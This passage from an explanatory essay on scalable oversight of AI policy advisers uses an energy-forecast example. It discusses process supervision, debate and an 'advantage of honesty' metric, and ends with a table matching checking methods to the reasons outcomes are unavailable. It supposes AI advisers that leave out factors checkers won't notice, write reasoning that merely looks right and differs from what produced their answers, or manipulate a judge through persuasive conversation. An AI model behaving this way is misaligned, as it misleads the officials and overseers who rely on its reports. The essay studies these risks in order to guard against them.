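But small errors can compound. If each of those five figures is 5 per cent too high, the estimate of the electricity that cars use will be 28 per cent too high (1.05⁵ = 1.28). No single expert would have much reason to object, since 5 per cent is well within the normal uncertainty of a twenty-year forecast. The AI might also leave something out, such as self-driving taxis that spend all day on the road, and experts who check only the listed steps won't notice.

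A confident but wrong adviser can also pass because the reasoning an AI writes down may not be what produced its answer. If developers train the AI on people's approval of each step, it could learn to write steps that merely look right. People may also reject a good step because they can't follow it, and process supervision would then limit the AI to what its overseers understand. That limit may be worth accepting for a national plan, but it gives up some of the benefit of an AI that is better than people.

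### Letting two AI systems argue

Debate is meant to make up for what the judge doesn't know by giving each AI an incentive to point out the other's mistakes. If exposing a lie is easier than defending one, the honest side should usually win even when the judge couldn't have found the flaw alone.

How often the judge reaches the right answer is a flawed measure of oversight, as Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. Today's models usually tell the truth, so a judge who believed everything they said would do very well without overseeing anything. A better measure is how much more the AI gains by arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, because without that advantage it has no incentive to be honest. Suppose the judge gives the right answer a probability of 80 per cent after hearing the AI argue for it, and the wrong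 answer 60 per cent after hearing the AI argue for that. Honesty then has an advantage of ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or about 0.29.

One study compared several methods on 100 school mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. Debate gave honesty the largest advantage, and the advantage grew when the debaters were more persuasive. Letting the judge question a single AI adviser worked worst. It gave honesty less of an advantage than leaving the judge to decide alone, apparently because the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. If officials respond the same way, a minister who discusses the energy plan at length with one persuasive AI could end up worse informed than one who never spoke to it.

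Results from school mathematics may not carry over to energy policy, though. Sudhir and colleagues needed questions with known answers to measure the advantage of honesty, and they warn that methods that do well in their tests may work only where such answers exist. Yin and colleagues also checked their method on standard tests, including some in medicine and finance. In the debate game that Engels and colleagues studied, a judge far weaker than the debaters did hardly better than guessing.

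The TASTE study of research proposals comes closer to questions without a quick answer. The participating researchers discussed their views instead of holding formal debates, and the discussions didn't raise their overall agreement.

In a debate about reactors, one AI could argue for eight and the other for four, and each could expose the other's errors in arithmetic. But if both had learned from the same studies that demand would grow slowly, the judge probably wouldn't hear either AI question that assumption, even though it mattered most.

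### Matching the substitute to the problem

Several of these methods could fail to detect the same mistaken assumption. An adviser who wrongly believed that demand would grow slowly could still forecast next year's sales well, avoid contradictions, agree with other forecasters and show careful working. The ministry should therefore choose checks that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as a backtest on earlier energy forecasts and a review by specialists who have no access to the AI's reasoning. It should also consider why it lacks the outcome, since each method helps with only some of the possible reasons.

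| Method | The outcome comes late | The outcome is noisy | Nobody tried the alternative | People disagree about the standard | Finding out is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtesting | Helps, but history contains few separate twenty-year periods | Helps if there are many unrelated past events | No, except in simulations such as Freeciv | No | Only if similar events have already happened |
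| Consistency checks | Catch some errors at once | Help, because a contradiction is an error whatever happens | Catch contradictions between forecasts for each option | Catch decisions that break a rule everyone accepts | Catch some errors without running the risk |
| Reciprocal scoring | Helps if the judges don't share an error | Helps, because one lucky result can't decide the score | Helps if the judges understand what the policy would cause | Shows whether people agree, not who is right | Helps if the judges understand the danger |
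| Early indicators | Help while the link to the later outcome holds | Help if there are several separate indicators | No, because they follow only the chosen policy | No | Help if a safe test predicts dangerous behaviour |
| Checking the reasoning, including debate | Helps where people can judge each step | Helps, because the grade doesn't depend on luck | Helps compare the arguments for each option | Can show where people's values differ, but can't settle the matter | Helps if the reasoning covers every serious danger |
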